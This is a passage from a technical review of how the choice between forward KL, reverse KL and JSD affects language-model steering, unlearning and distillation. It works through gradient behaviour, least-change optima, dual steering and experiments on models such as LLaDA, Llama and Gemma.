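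Wang and colleagues changed verb forms, for instance making "runs" more likely than "run", and measured forward KL on all the other words. To isolate the benefit of the Fisher matrix, they repeated the procedure with ordinary length in its place. For the same change in the verb, using ordinary length typically made the KL on other words 1.30 times as high on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers, and the Fisher matrix's advantage was no longer significant in the deepest layers tested. The Qwen3-8B figure also leaves out many cases, because the length-based version reached only 23% to 36% of its targets there.

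In unlearning, the small change is an update to the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) starts from a forward KL on the retain set and replaces it with its second-order approximation, ½ΔᵀGΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and G is the corresponding Fisher matrix. It then multiplies the gradient that raises the loss on the forget set by the inverse of G. The resulting update mostly changes weights that have little effect on the retain predictions.

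G is far too large to store for a language model, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it. They also add a small constant to its diagonal, because inverting it is otherwise unstable. On the TOFU benchmark, which uses invented authors, a single update gave a better combination of forgetting and retained ability than earlier methods. The KL from the original model was also generally smaller on instruction-following data, even though they had not used that data to compute G. They compared their update with other unlearning methods and did not test forward against reverse KL, which both lead to the same G at second order.

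### When the approximation fails

The second-order formula becomes unreliable when the logits change a lot. In the last row of the first table, half the variance is more than four times the reverse KL. The formula can also give too low a value, and Entesari and colleagues point out that neither quantity is an upper bound on the other. Their own vectors were probably not small, since a summed KL of 47.5 over at most 512 tokens averages at least 0.09 per token. That is larger than in the third row of the table, where forward and reverse KL already differ by 5%.

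Long responses add a second problem, because the proven error bound includes sums over all the other positions. If every vector has the same norm, the bound grows roughly in proportion to response length, while the penalty's gradient at each position stays the same size. Entesari and colleagues therefore claim accuracy only for a fixed response length.

A third problem is that the formula can badly underestimate the divergence when a token starts with very low probability, even if little probability moves. Suppose "sofa" starts at 0.0001 and steering raises its logit by 3. Its probability rises only to 0.002, but reverse KL is 0.0041, nine times the 0.00045 that the formula gives. If the logit rises by 10 instead, the probability of "sofa" reaches 0.69. Forward KL is then 1.16 and reverse KL is 5.71, but the formula gives only 0.005, so a Fisher penalty would do almost nothing to stop this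 change.

The formula can give an inaccurate value and still lead to a good steering direction. Wang and colleagues tested this on small artificial models for which they could compute the best direction exactly. Their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance over which they could guarantee that the formula was accurate, yet the Fisher direction was almost the same as the best one.

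### Setting a steering vector's strength with a KL budget

Once a steering vector is built, the only choice left is its strength. Engineers often find this by trial and error, but they can instead set a KL budget, which limits how much the predictions can change, and calculate the strength from that limit.

Azizi and colleagues used a budget to shorten the reasoning that models write before answering mathematics questions. Forward KL is never more than a quarter of the squared length of the logit change, and their argument works equally well for reverse KL. If a vector of strength 1 changes the logits by a length a, and the change grows in proportion to the strength, a budget of ε therefore allows a strength of

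2√ε / a

Azizi and colleagues set ε to 0.001 and added a correction for the network's curvature. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the resulting steering strength was close to the strength at which accuracy on 500 problems began to fall. The average reasoning length fell from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 88.8% without steering. The budget may not hold for every token, because they estimated a as the median over 50 examples, and some texts will be more sensitive.

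*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applies a second-order budget to diffusion language models, which refine a text over many steps, and divides the steering strength among those steps.

A budget can also make comparisons between steering vectors fairer. To show that a vector carries a particular concept, researchers often compare it with random vectors of the same length, but these may disturb the model more or less than the real one. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead scaled every vector until its forward KL over 16 tokens on unrelated prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. It tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to flatter users. None of 320 random vectors had as large an average effect on the target behaviour as the real one. Of 320 vectors built from the same examples with the labels randomly swapped, four did, but all four pointed in nearly the same direction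 as the real vector.

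## How strongly each penalty corrects a confident error

After a large change, the value of a penalty is a poor guide to how strongly it pulls the model back. Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes as the logits change. A penalty close to its maximum can have almost no gradient, in which case it barely corrects the error.

### The gradient of each divergence

Raising one token's logit raises its probability and lowers all the others in proportion. For any penalty L, this gives

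∂L/∂z(v) = q(v) × [g(v) − Σ q(w) g(w)], with g(w) = ∂L/∂q(w)

For forward KL, g(w) is −p(w)/q(w), and its denominator cancels the q(v) at the front. For reverse KL, g(w) is ln[q(w)/p(w)] + 1, and for JSD it is ½ ln[q(w)/m(w)], where m is the midpoint of p and q. Nothing cancels the q(v) in these two cases, so it remains.

| Penalty | Gradient for the logit of token v |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | q(v) − p(v) |
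| Reverse KL | q(v) × [ln(q(v)/p(v)) − KL(q‖p)] |
| JSD | ½ q(v) × [ln(q(v)/m(v)) − KL(q‖m)] |

Training lowers a logit whose gradient is positive and raises one whose gradient is negative. The larger the gradient's magnitude, the more strongly training pushes the logit in that direction.

### Why a large loss can have a tiny gradient

Suppose that after "On Sunday they went for a", the original model assigns probabilities p = (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to "walk", "swim" and "sofa". An intervention then makes the model almost certain of the wrong word, "sofa", with q = (0.001, 0.001, 0.998).

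| Penalty | Value | Gradient for "walk" | Gradient for "swim" | Gradient for "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 5.71 | −0.499 | −0.449 | 0.948 |
| Reverse KL | 2.98 | −0.009 | −0.009 | 0.018 |
| JSD | 0.586 | −0.003 | −0.003 | 0.006 |

Forward KL pulls "sofa" down about 52 times as hard as reverse KL and 155 times as hard as JSD.

Under reverse KL, the bracket for "walk" and "swim" is about −9, but multiplying it by a probability of 0.001 leaves only about −0.009. The probability of "sofa" is nearly 1, but its bracket is nearly zero. This is because KL(q‖p) is the average of ln(q/p) under q, and q puts almost all its weight on "sofa", so the average (2.975) is almost the same as the value for "sofa" (2.994). The same thing happens under JSD, with m in place of p.

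Reverse KL and JSD are therefore high but flat. In this example, reverse KL can't exceed ln(1/0.05), or 3.00, and is already at 2.98. JSD is at 0.586 and would reach only 0.593 if "sofa" became certain. Forward KL has no upper bound and grows by about 0.95 for each further unit added to the logit of "sofa".

Reverse KL is weak against only some errors. The next table shows the pull on "sofa" as its probability rises from 0.05, with the rest split between "walk" and "swim" in their original proportions.

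| Probability of "sofa" | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 0.43 | 0.380 | 0.653 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.463 | 0.103 |
| 0.998 | 0.948 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 0.9998 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The two KL directions start out almost equal, as they do for any small change. Reverse KL then pulls harder until "sofa" reaches about 78%, after which forward KL takes over. When the other words keep their proportions, the reverse KL pull on a word with probability q is

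q × (1 − q) × D

where D is the difference between the two models' log-odds for that word, ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)]. As the model approaches certainty, D grows slowly while 1 − q shrinks quickly.

Reverse KL and JSD also pull only weakly on a word that the model has nearly dropped. When "swim" falls from 45% to 1% and the lost probability goes to "walk", forward KL pulls "swim" back up with a strength of 0.44, compared with 0.044 for reverse KL and 0.017 for JSD.

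A larger λ can't make reverse KL match forward KL on errors of every size. Multiplying reverse KL by 52 would make it match forward KL on the confident error, but would also make the penalty about 52 times as strong on small changes.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a theoretical paper on distillation, shows that, in general, the sum of the absolute gradients under forward KL is proportional to the total difference in probability between the two models, so the gradients vanish only when the predictions match. Under reverse KL, they also approach zero when ln(q/p) hardly varies across the tokens that the trained model is likely to produce, with the extreme case being a model that is certain of one token.

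A vanishing gradient slows training but does not change the optimum. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same limit for tokens the model has nearly dropped, and stresses that it concerns how fast the model learns under a finite training budget. Training on other text may still raise the probability of such a token.

Ignoring unlikely tokens can be useful. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains small "draft heads" that predict a large model's next few tokens to speed up generation. It argues that a gradient proportional to q keeps a small model from using its capacity on thousands of irrelevant tokens. In tests on Qwen3.5-35A3B, compared with cross-entropy, forward KL changed the share of accepted predictions by at most 0.2 percentage points, and reverse KL changed it by between −0.2 and +1.3 points. The difference in gradients mattered little there,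 perhaps because the draft heads already agreed with the large model most of the time.

### Stalled forgetting in masked diffusion models

Unlearning often starts from confident predictions, which reverse KL corrects most weakly. Garber and Tirer studied this problem in MDU, Lee and colleagues' method for pulling a masked diffusion model's answers towards an anchor. MDU's "anchor-last" loss has the reverse KL gradient, with the anchor in place of p, and the "anchor-first" alternative has the forward KL gradient.

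Their theorem concerns a position where the model gives one token a probability of 1 − ε, with ε at most ½. If the anchor gives every token some probability, the absolute anchor-last gradients add up to at most

C × ε × ln(V/ε)

where V is the vocabulary size and C depends only on the anchor. The proof shows that every term in the gradient shrinks with the leftover probability ε. The logarithm allows for the worst case, in which that leftover is spread evenly over all the other tokens. As ε approaches zero, so does the bound. The anchor-first pull on the memorized token instead approaches 1 minus the anchor's probability for it.

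Garber and Tirer also calculated the pull for a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens, the size LLaDA uses, and an anchor that treats all tokens as equally likely. When the memorized token has a probability of 0.90, anchor-last pulls on it harder than anchor-first does (1.26 versus 0.90). Above about 0.93, anchor-first pulls harder. It is 6 times as strong at 0.99 and 54 times as strong at 0.999.

They then checked whether real training stalls this way. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct on the invented authors in TOFU, unlearned 10% of them, and tracked the probability of the correct token at 7,211 positions in the forget answers. The two runs differed only in the direction of the KL.

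| Epoch | Anchor-last: mean probability | Anchor-last: positions above 0.99 | Anchor-first: mean probability | Anchor-first: positions above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 77.2% | 0.960 | 77.2% |
| 1 | 0.951 | 75.0% | 0.714 | 26.1% |
| 2 | 0.820 | 55.8% | 0.442 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.633 | 29.1% | 0.399 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 0.555 | 19.2% | 0.365 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 0.552 | 18.8% | 0.366 | 0.9% |

In the first epoch, anchor-last barely moved the memorized tokens, as the theorem predicts. But the starting point was extreme, because LLaDA had trained on the invented authors for 1,000 epochs and 92.2% of the positions began above 0.9.

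The theorem doesn't explain why the gap remained at the end, because both losses have the same minimum. Garber and Tirer suggest that the cause is the model's nonconvexity, which can make training get stuck before it reaches the minimum. The learning rate probably contributed too, because it followed a cosine schedule, which makes the steps very small towards the end of a run. Neither run should have reached zero anyway, because the anchor gives some of the correct tokens a high probability.

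The experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so gradients that are small at every position need not slow training. But when memorized and ordinary positions share a batch, the ordinary ones largely decide the update because their gradients are larger.

### Scores on the forget and retain sets

Garber and Tirer's method, Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (EMDU), uses the anchor-first loss and also hides the whole answer from the anchor. MDU hides the question from the anchor but leaves some of the answer visible, which can reveal the fact. For instance, given "[hidden] Yun-Hwa", the anchor may predict the rest of the author's name.

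The table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, both masked diffusion models. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers, so they should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

| Version | LLaDA forget | LLaDA retain | Dream forget | Dream retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| Anchor-last, answer partly visible (MDU) | 0.113 | 0.467 | 0.258 | 0.394 |
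| Anchor-first, answer partly visible | 0.031 | 0.644 | 0.000 | 0.512 |
| Anchor-last, answer hidden | 0.032 | 0.409 | 0.000 | 0.636 |
| Anchor-first, answer hidden (EMDU) | 0.030 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.855 |

Switching to anchor-first raised the retain score by 0.12 to 0.39 in all four comparisons. But on Dream, with the answer partly visible, the score on general world facts fell from 0.673 to 0.464.

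These experiments apply KL only to the forget set and use cross-entropy as the retain term in every version. The higher retain scores therefore show that the choice of forget loss can change how much damage the retain term has to prevent, but they aren't evidence that forward KL is the better retain penalty. The forget loss may have this effect because a model trained with a loss that stalls on memorized tokens needs longer or more aggressive training to forget them. Garber and Tirer tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each version, but they didn't test this explanation.

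A stronger retain term did not fix MDU. Raising the term's weight from 1 to as much as 5 improved retention on the retain set but reduced forgetting.

EMDU's forget scores are so low partly because the trained models usually give empty answers to forget questions. LLaDA did so for 71.8% of them and Dream for 99.0%, but neither did so for more than 0.5% of the other questions. Empty answers alone don't explain EMDU's retain scores. When Garber and Tirer trained LLaDA directly to give empty answers to forget questions, it scored 0.137 on the forget set and only 0.513 on the retain set.

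Most of these figures come from single training runs. Two further runs of EMDU gave similar results, with retain scores averaging 0.794 on LLaDA and 0.857 on Dream over the three runs.

EMDU's lead over MDU is less certain than the effect of KL direction. Lee and colleagues reported much better results for MDU than Garber and Tirer could reproduce. With an anchor that treats all tokens as equally likely, Lee and colleagues' LLaDA model scored 0.069 on the forget set and 0.868 on the retain set, compared with 0.870 on the retain set before unlearning. Garber and Tirer had no released checkpoints to start from, and found that the public code by default drew its retain examples from data meant for evaluation. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison of directions, because Garber and Tirer ran all four versions themselves.

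### Methods that chose reverse KL for forgetting

Two earlier papers on ordinary language models reached the opposite conclusion about the forget term. In *RKLD*, Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024) used reverse KL to train the original model to match a "teacher" on the forget set. The teacher's predictions leave out the unwanted facts. To build it, they trained the model further on the forget set, subtracted eight times each resulting logit increase from the original model's logits, and left the other logits unchanged.

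They gave two reasons for using reverse KL. It concentrates on tokens that the teacher has made unlikely, which are the ones the model should forget. It also puts less pressure on the model to copy the teacher's likely tokens, some of which are likely only because softmax redistributes the probability removed from other tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested both directions of KL on Llama-2-7B with the same teacher. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the forget set. On this benchmark, a p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting.

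| Share of authors forgotten | Forget quality, reverse KL | Forget quality, forward KL | Probability of forgotten answers, reverse KL | Probability of forgotten answers, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.966 | 0.479 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 0.793 | 0.00003 | 0.028 | 0.174 |
| 10% | 0.518 | 0.00000001 | 0.038 | 0.257 |

Reverse KL clearly led to better forgetting on the two larger sets, but the comparison has no scores for retained ability, so it can't show which KL direction gave the better trade-off.

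RKLD doesn't require a retain penalty, but Wang and colleagues tried adding one. When they removed 5% of the authors, a KL penalty raised the overall utility score from 0.562 to 0.612 but lowered forget quality from 0.793 to 0.493. Cross-entropy raised utility to 0.581 and lowered forget quality to 0.666. They label the KL penalty "FKL", but their formula puts the trained model first, which makes it a reverse KL.

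*Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler target. At each position in a forget answer, it takes the current model's prediction and lowers the correct token's probability to 1/V, the chance of picking that token at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The forget loss is a reverse KL to this target, and the retain penalty is a forward KL to the original model.

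Vasilev and colleagues chose reverse KL for forgetting because it heavily penalizes confidence in a token that the target makes unlikely. They accepted that it might reduce diversity, but expected the loss to be small because the target changes little apart from one token. In a test on BBC News articles with Llama 2 7B, they tuned a forward KL version to preserve about as much as the reverse KL version, and the reverse KL version forgot more. This comparison is fairer than the one for RKLD because it holds preservation roughly constant.

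### Why the forgetting results can disagree

The gradient formulas suggest how both sets of results could be right. Forward KL is better at moving a model away from certainty, after which reverse KL is better at reducing the probability further. For example, if the target for an answer token is 1/32,000, as it would be for Unilogit on Llama 2, forward KL pulls the token's probability down 58 times as hard as reverse KL when that probability is 0.999. Once it has fallen to 0.25, reverse KL pulls 7 times as hard as forward KL.

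The experiments fit this pattern loosely. Garber and Tirer began with most tokens at probabilities above 0.99, where forward KL pulls harder than reverse KL. The Llama 2 model in the news test was much less certain of its articles and reproduced them only partially. In RKLD, forward KL left the forgotten answers at an average probability of up to 0.257, in the range where its pull is weaker than reverse KL's. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the methods also differ in their targets, models and training lengths.

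The amount of useful training signal may also matter. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), another method that trains a model to forget by distillation, found that forward KL worked better than reverse KL when only the early tokens carried a useful signal. It suggests that the model may learn well with either direction when the signal covers the whole response.

### From the forget term to the retain term

The same algebra applies to a retain penalty, since it depends only on p, q and the direction of the KL. But a forget loss starts with a large error to remove, while a retain penalty starts at q = p, where there is no error and its gradient is zero. That gradient can vanish through overconfidence only if the target loss first drives the model far from p.

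Under reverse KL, a word's final probability can depend on where it starts. Suppose an intervention can change only the logit of "sofa", the target loss pushes that logit up with a constant strength of 0.5, and λ is 1. If "sofa" starts at 5%, its probability stops rising at about 55% under forward KL and at 33% under reverse KL, whose pull is stronger in this range. But if one large training step pushed "sofa" past 89%, the reverse KL pull would drop below 0.5 and the probability would keep rising. Forward KL would bring it back to 55%. A larger λ moves the reverse KL threshold closer to 100% but doesn't remove it.

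Unlearning can produce the kind of confident error that reverse KL and JSD barely correct, such as the repeated formatting header that Yao and colleagues saw. Either penalty might still have prevented that collapse by counteracting it earlier, so the gradients at the end don't show which penalty is safer over a whole run.

Vasilev and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL as the retain penalty. They used Unilogit to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct forget 100 famous people from the RWKU benchmark, changing only the direction of the retain penalty between runs.

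| Retain penalty | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 20.44 | 65.65 | 65.65 | 6.734 |
| Reverse KL | 20.35 | 65.62 | 65.69 | 6.734 |

The differences are negligible, including in fluency, which is used as a measure of diversity. Forward KL was kept mainly because other methods use it.

This test is weaker evidence than it looks. Vasilev and colleagues say elsewhere that RWKU has no retain set available during training, and they don't specify which text the penalty used here. After rounding, the forward KL scores also match those of a Unilogit run in their main RWKU results that they describe as having no retain penalty. The penalty may therefore have had little effect with either KL direction. If it did have an effect, the model may have changed too little on the retain text for the two directions to behave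 differently. In either case, the result wouldn't show how each direction responds to a confident error.

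## Which compromise between change and preservation each KL direction selects

Gradients determine how training proceeds, but the direction of the KL can also affect where it ends. A fair comparison of the endpoints fixes the effect that the intervention must have and looks for the distribution that achieves it with the least change:

minimise KL(p‖q) or KL(q‖p) over q, subject to q having the required effect

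A retain penalty solves the same problem without fixing the size of the effect in advance. Each λ leads to an effect of some size, and the optimum is the smallest change that achieves it.

### When the direction makes no difference

Suppose the only requirement is that a set of words, S, gets a total probability of c, and q can otherwise be any distribution. The chain rule for KL splits each divergence into three parts:

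KL(p‖q) = KL between the totals + p(S) × KL within S + (1 − p(S)) × KL outside S

KL(q‖p) = KL between the totals + c × KL within S + (1 − c) × KL outside S

The requirement fixes the total probability inside and outside S, so only the other two parts of the divergence can vary. Both are zero if the words inside S keep their probabilities relative to each other and the words outside S do too. Forward and reverse KL therefore have the same optimum, as do JSD and the other f-divergences.

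For example, the probabilities of "walk", "swim" and "sofa" might change from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.30, 0.27, 0.43). The forward and reverse KL of this change differ, but each is the smallest possible when "sofa" has a probability of 0.43.

Forgetting a memorized token at one position is a requirement of this kind, with c close to zero. Unilogit's target lowers one token's probability and keeps the others in the same proportions to each other, which is exactly the least-change answer. If forward and reverse KL lead to different side effects here, the cause must be something this calculation leaves out, such as weights shared between positions or training that stops before the optimum.

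### Exponential and reciprocal weights

Steering often targets a property that varies by degree, such as formality. Suppose each word v has a score s(v), and the average score under q must be c. The two KL directions now select different distributions q.

For reverse KL, adding Lagrange multipliers θ for the average score and ν for the total probability, then setting the derivative with respect to q(v) to zero, gives

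ln [q(v)/p(v)] + 1 − θ s(v) − ν = 0

so each word's probability is multiplied by an exponential weight, where Z makes the total 1:

q(v) = p(v) exp(θ s(v)) / Z

For forward KL, with multipliers η and κ, the same step gives

−p(v)/q(v) − η s(v) + κ = 0

Multiplying by q(v) and summing over all words shows that κ = 1 + ηc. The weight is therefore a reciprocal:

q(v) = p(v) / [1 − η (s(v) − c)]

Suppose three equally likely outcomes have scores 0, 1 and 2, and their average score must rise from 1 to 1.5. Reverse KL multiplies the weight by 2.30 for each extra point of score, which gives q = (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). Forward KL, with η = 0.954, divides the original probabilities by 2.43, 1.48 and 0.52, which gives q = (0.137, 0.226, 0.637). Compared with forward KL, reverse KL removes more probability from the lowest-scoring outcome and less from the middle one.

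The answers are close here, but they can be far apart when the highest-scoring word is very unlikely. Suppose an engineer wants more formal greetings and requires an average formality of 1.

| Greeting | Formality | Original probability | Least reverse KL | Least forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | 0 | 0.9000 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| "Hello" | 1 | 0.0999 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| "Salutations" | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

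Reverse KL reaches the target mainly through "Hello", a word the original model already used. Forward KL leaves "Hello" where it was and makes "Salutations" 4,500 times as likely. Its reciprocal weight grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero, so even a very rare word can gain enough probability to reach the target. In return, forward KL keeps "Hi" at 0.45, compared with 0.08 under reverse KL. This result fits forward KL's mode-covering label, but a user might well prefer reverse KL's mode-seeking answer.

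The two solutions also need different penalty weights. If the target loss is the negative of the average score, λ is 1/θ for reverse KL and 1/η for forward KL. Reaching an average score of 1 requires λ = 0.22 under reverse KL and λ = 1.00 under forward KL. At λ = 1, reverse KL would raise the average only to 0.23.

Statisticians use both formulas to reweight a sample as little as possible until its averages satisfy a model. According to *Empirical phi-divergence test statistics for testing simple null hypotheses* (2015), swapping the two distributions in the KL turns one standard method, empirical likelihood, into another, exponential tilting. Lee and Bera (2026), in *Cressie–Read Power Divergence for Moment-Based Estimation*, derive the weights for a family of divergences, with exponential and reciprocal weights as special cases. They show that when the model is correct, the choice of divergence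 within this family affects the estimates only at second order. For small interventions, the choice between forward and reverse KL also matters only at second order, because both give weights of approximately 1 + θ(s(v) − c).

### Changing the odds between two words

Some interventions are meant to change the balance between particular words and leave everything else alone. Suppose the original model continues "He is my" with "father" (0.54), "mother" (0.06) or "friend" (0.40). An engineer steering from male to female wants "mother" to have 90% of the combined probability of "father" and "mother". This requirement doesn't set the size of that combined probability, so it doesn't set the probability of "friend" either.

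The pair starts with a total of 0.60. If its new total is m, the chain rule gives

KL(p‖q) = KL between the totals + 0.60 × KL within the pair

KL(q‖p) = KL between the totals + m × KL within the pair

The requirement fixes the KL within the pair at 1.76 in both directions. Forward KL multiplies this value by the pair's original total, so changing m does not reduce the penalty, and the lowest-penalty solution swaps the pair's probabilities. "Mother" gets 0.54, "father" gets 0.06 and "friend" stays at 0.40.

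Reverse KL multiplies the divergence within the pair by the pair's new total probability, m, so lowering m reduces this part of the penalty. At the optimum, m is 0.21 and "mother" reaches only 0.18, while "friend", which has nothing to do with the intervention, rises to 0.79.

Philosophers have long argued over the same asymmetry in the Judy Benjamin problem. A soldier lost on an exercise thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in friendly Blue territory and two in enemy Red territory. A radio message then tells her that, if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in its headquarters area is ¾. Minimising KL(new beliefs‖old beliefs), as Bas van Fraassen did, raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to 0.533, although the message gave no information about that. Minimising KL(old beliefs‖new beliefs) leaves it at 0.5.

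Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, and Grove (2013), in *Probability Update*, defend the answer of 0.5 with different arguments. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* discusses an interpretation of the other answer in which Judy assumes the message left out nothing relevant. The dispute is about what a person should infer from incomplete information. The engineer's case is simpler because leaving "friend" unchanged is part of the goal.

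### Dual coordinates

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, turn this property of forward KL into a steering method. They work with the vector h that enters a model's last layer. Each token v has its own vector w(v), and its logit is the product w(v)·h. The logarithm of the softmax denominator is

A(h) = ln Σ exp(w(v)·h)

and its gradient is the average token vector, weighted by the model's probabilities q(v):

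φ(h) = ∇A(h) = Σ q(v) w(v)

Park and colleagues call φ the dual coordinates. If A is strictly convex, each h corresponds to exactly one φ, so h and φ are two descriptions of the same predictions. With P(h) for the predictions from h, the KL between two sets of predictions becomes

KL(P(h₀)‖P(h)) = A(h) − A(h₀) − φ(h₀)·(h − h₀)

A straight line in h is generally curved in φ. Park and colleagues prove that points on a straight line in h minimise a weighted sum of reverse KLs to the predictions at its two ends, while points on a straight line in φ minimise a weighted sum of forward KLs.

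Park and colleagues illustrate this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. At the midpoint in h between "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image of a black-and-white dog is much more likely than at either end, because it partly fits both captions. At the midpoint in φ, the model spreads its probability over the images that fit either caption. They compare the h blend to logical AND and the φ blend to logical OR.

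### From forward KL to dual steering

To steer towards a concept, Park and colleagues start from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from h. The probe multiplies h by a vector β, adds a constant and converts the result into the probability that the concept is present. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to h. Park and colleagues instead look for the h with the smallest forward KL from the starting point h₀, subject to β·h equalling a chosen value c.

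In the formula for the KL, only A(h) − φ(h₀)·h depends on h. With a multiplier t for the required reading, setting the derivative to zero gives

φ(h) = φ(h₀) + tβ

The best way to reach the reading is to add the probe vector to φ instead of h, which is why the method is called dual steering.

A further result concerns side effects. Park and colleagues sort the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". They call a distribution concept-factorizable if every pair has the same odds, so that "uncle" and "aunt" are in the same ratio as "father" and "mother". The forward KL then splits into

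original total of all pairs × KL for the concept + KL for everything else

where "everything else" means the total of each pair and the probability of each neutral token. If the probe's reading fixes the odds, steering can change only the last term. The smallest overall change is then also the smallest side effect. Under reverse KL, the new total of the pairs replaces the original one, and probability can leak to neutral tokens, as it did to "friend".

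Ordinary steering in the last layer adds tδ to h, which adds tδ·w(v) to the logit of v for any vector δ. This is the exponential weighting derived above, with δ·w(v) as the score. Of all changes that raise the average score by a given amount, ordinary steering therefore has the smallest reverse KL. Park and colleagues use this connection to explain why ordinary steering leaks.

### Computing the path

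The dual coordinates are an average of token vectors, so φ can't leave the region that those vectors enclose. A large tβ may point outside it, where no set of predictions exists. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps. A small change Δh changes φ by approximately FΔh, where F is the same Fisher matrix that MISVO uses, here recomputed at each step. Their algorithm repeats four operations:

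1. Compute F from the current predictions.
2. Solve (F + αI)v = β for v, with α = 0.005.
3. Rescale v to a fixed step length and add it to h.
4. Stop when the concept's probability reaches 0.9999.

The constant α handles cases where the model is too certain. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", F contains no information about the difference between "father" and "mother", and the equation has no solution without α. The α term first moves h towards less certain predictions, and steps along β then become possible.

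The experiments use Gemma-3-4B, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so computing F in full would be slow. Park and colleagues keep only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step and solve the equation approximately with 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method.

A single small step would have the same direction under reverse KL, because the two KLs agree to second order. Recomputing F along the way makes the steps add up to the forward-KL solution.

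### Results on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B from verbs towards their third-person, "-ing" and past forms, and from English words towards French ones. They built more than 300 token pairs and took contexts from web text. On MetaCLIP-2, where images take the place of tokens, they changed the colour or shape of drawn objects and swapped things in photographs, such as dogs for cats.

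Two examples illustrate leakage. After a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", Gemma-3-4B gives high probability to verbs such as "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved their probability to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering eventually did the same, but along the way it gave a lot of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Ordinary steering of "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog made a picture of both animals the top result at intermediate strengths.

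Park and colleagues measured side effects in three ways at each level of the concept's probability: the total probability of the pairs, which should stay constant, the forward KL for everything else, and the change in the ranking of likely tokens or images. Dual steering did better on all three for English to French on Gemma-3-4B, and for yellow to green and carrot to broccoli on MetaCLIP-2. Dual steering minimises a forward KL, so its advantage on that measure is partly built in. The other two measures are more independent evidence.

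The experiments don't isolate the effect of KL direction, because dual steering also has to satisfy a probe reading on h, while ordinary steering has to satisfy an average score. A cleaner test would compare dual steering with minimising reverse KL for the same probe reading. Some of dual steering's benefit may come from using the Fisher matrix at all, which would help under either direction.

### Where ordinary steering does as well

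Ordinary steering leaks little if the total probability of the pairs stays constant. This can happen when the pairs hold nearly all the probability from the start and the steering vector favours every paired token over every neutral one. Similarly, if the pair in the "father" example started with a total probability of 0.999 instead of 0.60, the reverse-KL optimum would raise "friend" only from 0.001 to 0.006.

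The effect of steering also depends on how the vector is built. Park and colleagues computed one set of vectors from differences between average values of h and another from differences between average values of φ. With the h vectors, ordinary steering kept the total of the pairs steady for several concepts, and the KL for everything else stayed low. Steering vectors are usually built this way, so the leakage may be less common in practice than the theory suggests. The ranking of the other tokens could still shift considerably, so Park and colleagues continue to recommend dual steering.

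The guarantee also assumes that all vectors h with the same probe reading express the concept equally strongly. In the experiments, dual-steered predictions usually expressed the concept less strongly than real contexts with the same reading. Real predictions may not be concept-factorizable either. Dual steering still had smaller side effects when the probe assumption failed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them in that case.

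The method also has a more practical limit, since it applies to the last layer but most steering acts on earlier ones. In *FishBack*, Wang and colleagues tested using the last layer's Fisher matrix in earlier layers without the Jacobian that adapts it to them. The unadapted matrix reached only 22% to 37% of the targets on Llama-3-8B and 13% to 20% on Qwen3-8B, compared with at least 98% for the adapted matrix. On Qwen3-8B, where both versions reached the targets, the KL on other words was typically 1.4 to 3.6 times as high without the Jacobian, depending on the layer. On the two larger models, using the unadapted matrix was no better than ignoring the Fisher matrix, because it barely changed the steering direction.

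### Unlearning in image diffusion models

Unlearning reverses the kind of requirement, since the model has to move away from something. In *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding treat this as a least-change problem for models that generate images. Let u be the distribution of the images to forget. In the notation used here, with p for the original model, they compare two problems:

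- Reverse KL: minimise KL(q‖p), subject to KL(q‖u) ≥ b
- Forward KL: minimise KL(p‖q), subject to KL(u‖q) ≥ b

With a multiplier μ for the requirement, the reverse-KL problem becomes one of minimising KL(q‖p) − μ KL(q‖u). Collecting the terms in ln q and setting the derivative to zero gives a ratio of distributions, for μ below 1:

q ∝ p^(1/(1−μ)) / u^(μ/(1−μ))

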